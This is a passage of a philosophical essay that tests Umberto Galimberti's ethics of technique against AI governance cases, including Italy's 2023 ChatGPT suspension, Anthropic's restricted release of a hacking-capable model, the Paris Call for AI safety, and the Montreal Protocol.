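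The German sociologist Max Weber proposed judging actions by their foreseeable consequences. Galimberti replies that people can now do far more than they can foresee. He treats the philosopher Hans Jonas as merely reviving Weber's proposal. This is unfair to Jonas, whose 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility* starts from the same gap between power and foresight. Jonas concluded that when humanity's survival might be at stake, people should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one, a rule they can follow without knowing what will happen.

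Some consequences are also easy to foresee. Anyone can predict that criminals will want a model that is good at breaking into computers, even though nobody can list every crime that people will commit with it.

Galimberti told IHU that ethics will work only if it becomes part of the psyche. Everyone recognises rape as immoral, he says, but people do not feel the same about pollution, although there are laws against it. An engineer who would never read a colleague's diary may likewise feel no guilt about training a model on a million strangers' messages. Laws can partly substitute for conscience, however, since a factory owner may fit a filter only to avoid a fine.

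### What a wayfarer would decide

Galimberti's alternative is the ethics of the wayfarer. A traveller cares only about the destination, so the places on the way do not exist for him. A wayfarer has no destination or map, and decides whether to climb a mountain or go round it when he reaches it. In 2014 Galimberti gave him one criterion, to choose the lesser evil rather than the good. The 2023 extract contrasts Ulysses' journey home to Ithaca, where every place is just a stage on the way, with Dante's version, where he sails beyond the known world and drowns, so Galimberti is not promising that wayfarers will be safe.

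A regulator who followed this ethics would compare the harm of allowing, restricting or banning each AI system, and decide again when the system changed, rather than try to write a final code for AI. Italy's data protection authority did something similar in 2023. At the end of March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to people in Italy. The company reopened it four weeks later, with an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. But the authority was applying a general European law, so it relied more on fixed rules than Galimberti's wayfarer would.

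An engineer might discover that a medical chatbot sometimes gets children's doses wrong. She could leave it running, shut it down or block questions about children's doses. Blocking them seems the lesser evil if it only inconveniences parents, since a wrong dose could poison a child. But if many users live far from a doctor, blocking the questions may also lead to deaths, and the criterion provides no way to weigh those deaths against deaths from wrong doses.

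Blečić raises this problem in her review, asking what will guide people in specific situations if they reject every prescriptive ethics. She says the book does offer a standard, since Galimberti wants the life of the Earth to become the measure of all things. He also calls for brotherhood among peoples and an end to states. A regulator who applied this standard would count a data centre's use of water and electricity as well as any harm to its users, but it is unclear who would regulate without states. Blečić also points out that a fraternal society is itself a goal, and wayfarers are supposed to live without goals. She reports that others have hailed the book as a future classic, but she considers Galimberti's proposals well-intentioned and in need of a broader and more nuanced basis.

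Deciding case by case also conflicts with Galimberti's premise that the effects of many actions add up. If a hundred firms each release a slightly more capable model, every release may look harmless compared with the last, while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Someone would have to set a limit on the total in advance, which is the kind of prescription Galimberti thinks ethics can no longer give.

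### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

A decision by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, tests his argument. In April 2026 it gave access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

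Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to the public, and its April decision not to do so counts against Galimberti's claim that in the technical age people must do everything they can do. Anthropic's stated reason also fits Weber's ethics of responsibility, because the company foresaw a danger and acted before the public had the model.

The June release supports Galimberti's view. Anthropic had already built the model, and it withheld this class of model from the public for only about two months. By then, the question of whether the public should have such a model had largely become a technical question about which requests the model should answer. Galimberti describes something similar when he writes that technique turns its errors into opportunities for self-correction.

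Epoch AI's estimate also suggests why a company might not hold a model back for long. If rivals kept to the trend, they would have the same ability about seven months later, and the restriction would then protect far fewer people. A short delay can still help, because it gives organisations time to repair flaws before others can use such a model to exploit them.

Anthropic can stop only its own models, so it also has less power than Galimberti's air traffic controllers, who can halt all flights because nobody else can guide the planes.

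The case therefore refutes the claim that whoever can do something must do it, but not the weaker claim that competition limits how long anyone can refuse. A company that withheld a profitable model for years while its rivals sold similar ones would be much stronger evidence against him.

### The Paris Call

Rivals could escape this pressure by agreeing on the same limits. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

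This is close to what Galimberti means by an ethics that can only plead. The shared alerts could be useful, and they suit a wayfarer, who deals with each difficulty as it comes. But a company that stopped at a limit it had set for itself could not be sure that its competitors would stop too.

But one weak agreement does not show that strong ones are impossible. Blečić notes that Galimberti's book lists holes in the ozone layer among the dangers. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible by fixed amounts on a fixed schedule, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. AI is a harder case because manufacturers could find substitutes for those chemicals and no army depended on them for an advantage.

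### Fate and choice

The main objection to Galimberti is that he presents the choices of firms and states as fate, and the Montreal Protocol supports this objection. The theologian Vito Mancuso (2023) wrote in *La Stampa* that building AI takes so much technical and economic power that perhaps eight people in the world make the decisions about it, or eighty, but not many more. Demichelis (2025), in *Carlo Galli e il controllo della tecnica*, quotes Galli's view that digitalisation, if it is a revolution, is one "from above", carried out by economic or political power. Galli wants politics to free itself from technique and think about ends again.

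If eighty people decide, courts and voters can identify them and hold them to account. Galimberti could answer that they are functionaries too, and that investors would replace anyone who refused to compete. This may be true of a chief executive, but a government can impose rules on every firm in its market at once.

Galimberti has little faith in governments, partly because he thinks voters cannot judge technical questions. In his 2015 essay he says that only specialists can competently assess assisted reproduction, nuclear power or genetically modified organisms, and that everyone else follows a party or whoever is most persuasive on television. Nuclear power is an awkward example for him, because Italians voted against it in referendums in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and the country had closed its last reactors by 1990. The voters may have judged badly, but they stopped a technology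 that Italy had the means to use. But Italy kept importing electricity from French reactors, which is more consistent with his view.

Medicine provides another counterexample. Donatelli (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, democrazia e valori umanistici*, recalls that early bioethics in the 1970s connected new techniques, such as organ transplants and in vitro fertilisation, to the aims of democratic societies. It encouraged people to rethink traditional ethics instead of defending it against a technology supposedly out of control. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The work later resumed under safety rules. *La questione della tecnica* observes, however, that public debate moved from biotechnology to AI within a few years, although the ethical problems of biotechnology remained unsolved and regulation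 was rather partial.

Galimberti concedes that politics can still make decisions where technique has gaps. AI leaves some gaps, and Tafani (2023), in *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale e cattura culturale*, calls the belief that all AI-based systems work a fallacy. If a welfare office's software wrongly stops people's benefits, a minister can withdraw it for failing at its own task.

### Whether he is a technopessimist

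Lanza and Abrahão argue that Galimberti is neither a technopessimist nor a fatalist, because he credits people with adaptation, anticipation and imagination. People survived without fixed instincts by adapting the world to their needs. They give things meaning by anticipating how they will use them, so a glass is a container to someone about to drink and a weapon to someone about to attack. Imagination lets them picture worlds that do not yet exist. Lanza and Abrahão conclude that people can use these capacities to resist technique.

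Anticipation, imagination and adaptation offer less hope than they seem to. In *Man in the Age of Technics*, Galimberti says that technique eventually deprives people of the ability to anticipate, and the Promethean gap is itself a failure of imagination. Adaptation is no safeguard either, since the functionary he describes is perfectly adapted to the apparatus. Lanza and Abrahão themselves quote his statement that it will be impossible to limit technique. He told IHU that we are in a dead end and that hope is useless.

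Their best evidence is the end of his argument, where he places a "feeble hope" in people's ability to understand more. He says this would not be enough to dominate technique, but would at least prevent it from developing without people's knowledge. He is therefore slightly less pessimistic about people understanding technique than about their controlling it. But he doesn't explain why people who understood a technology better could not also regulate it better.
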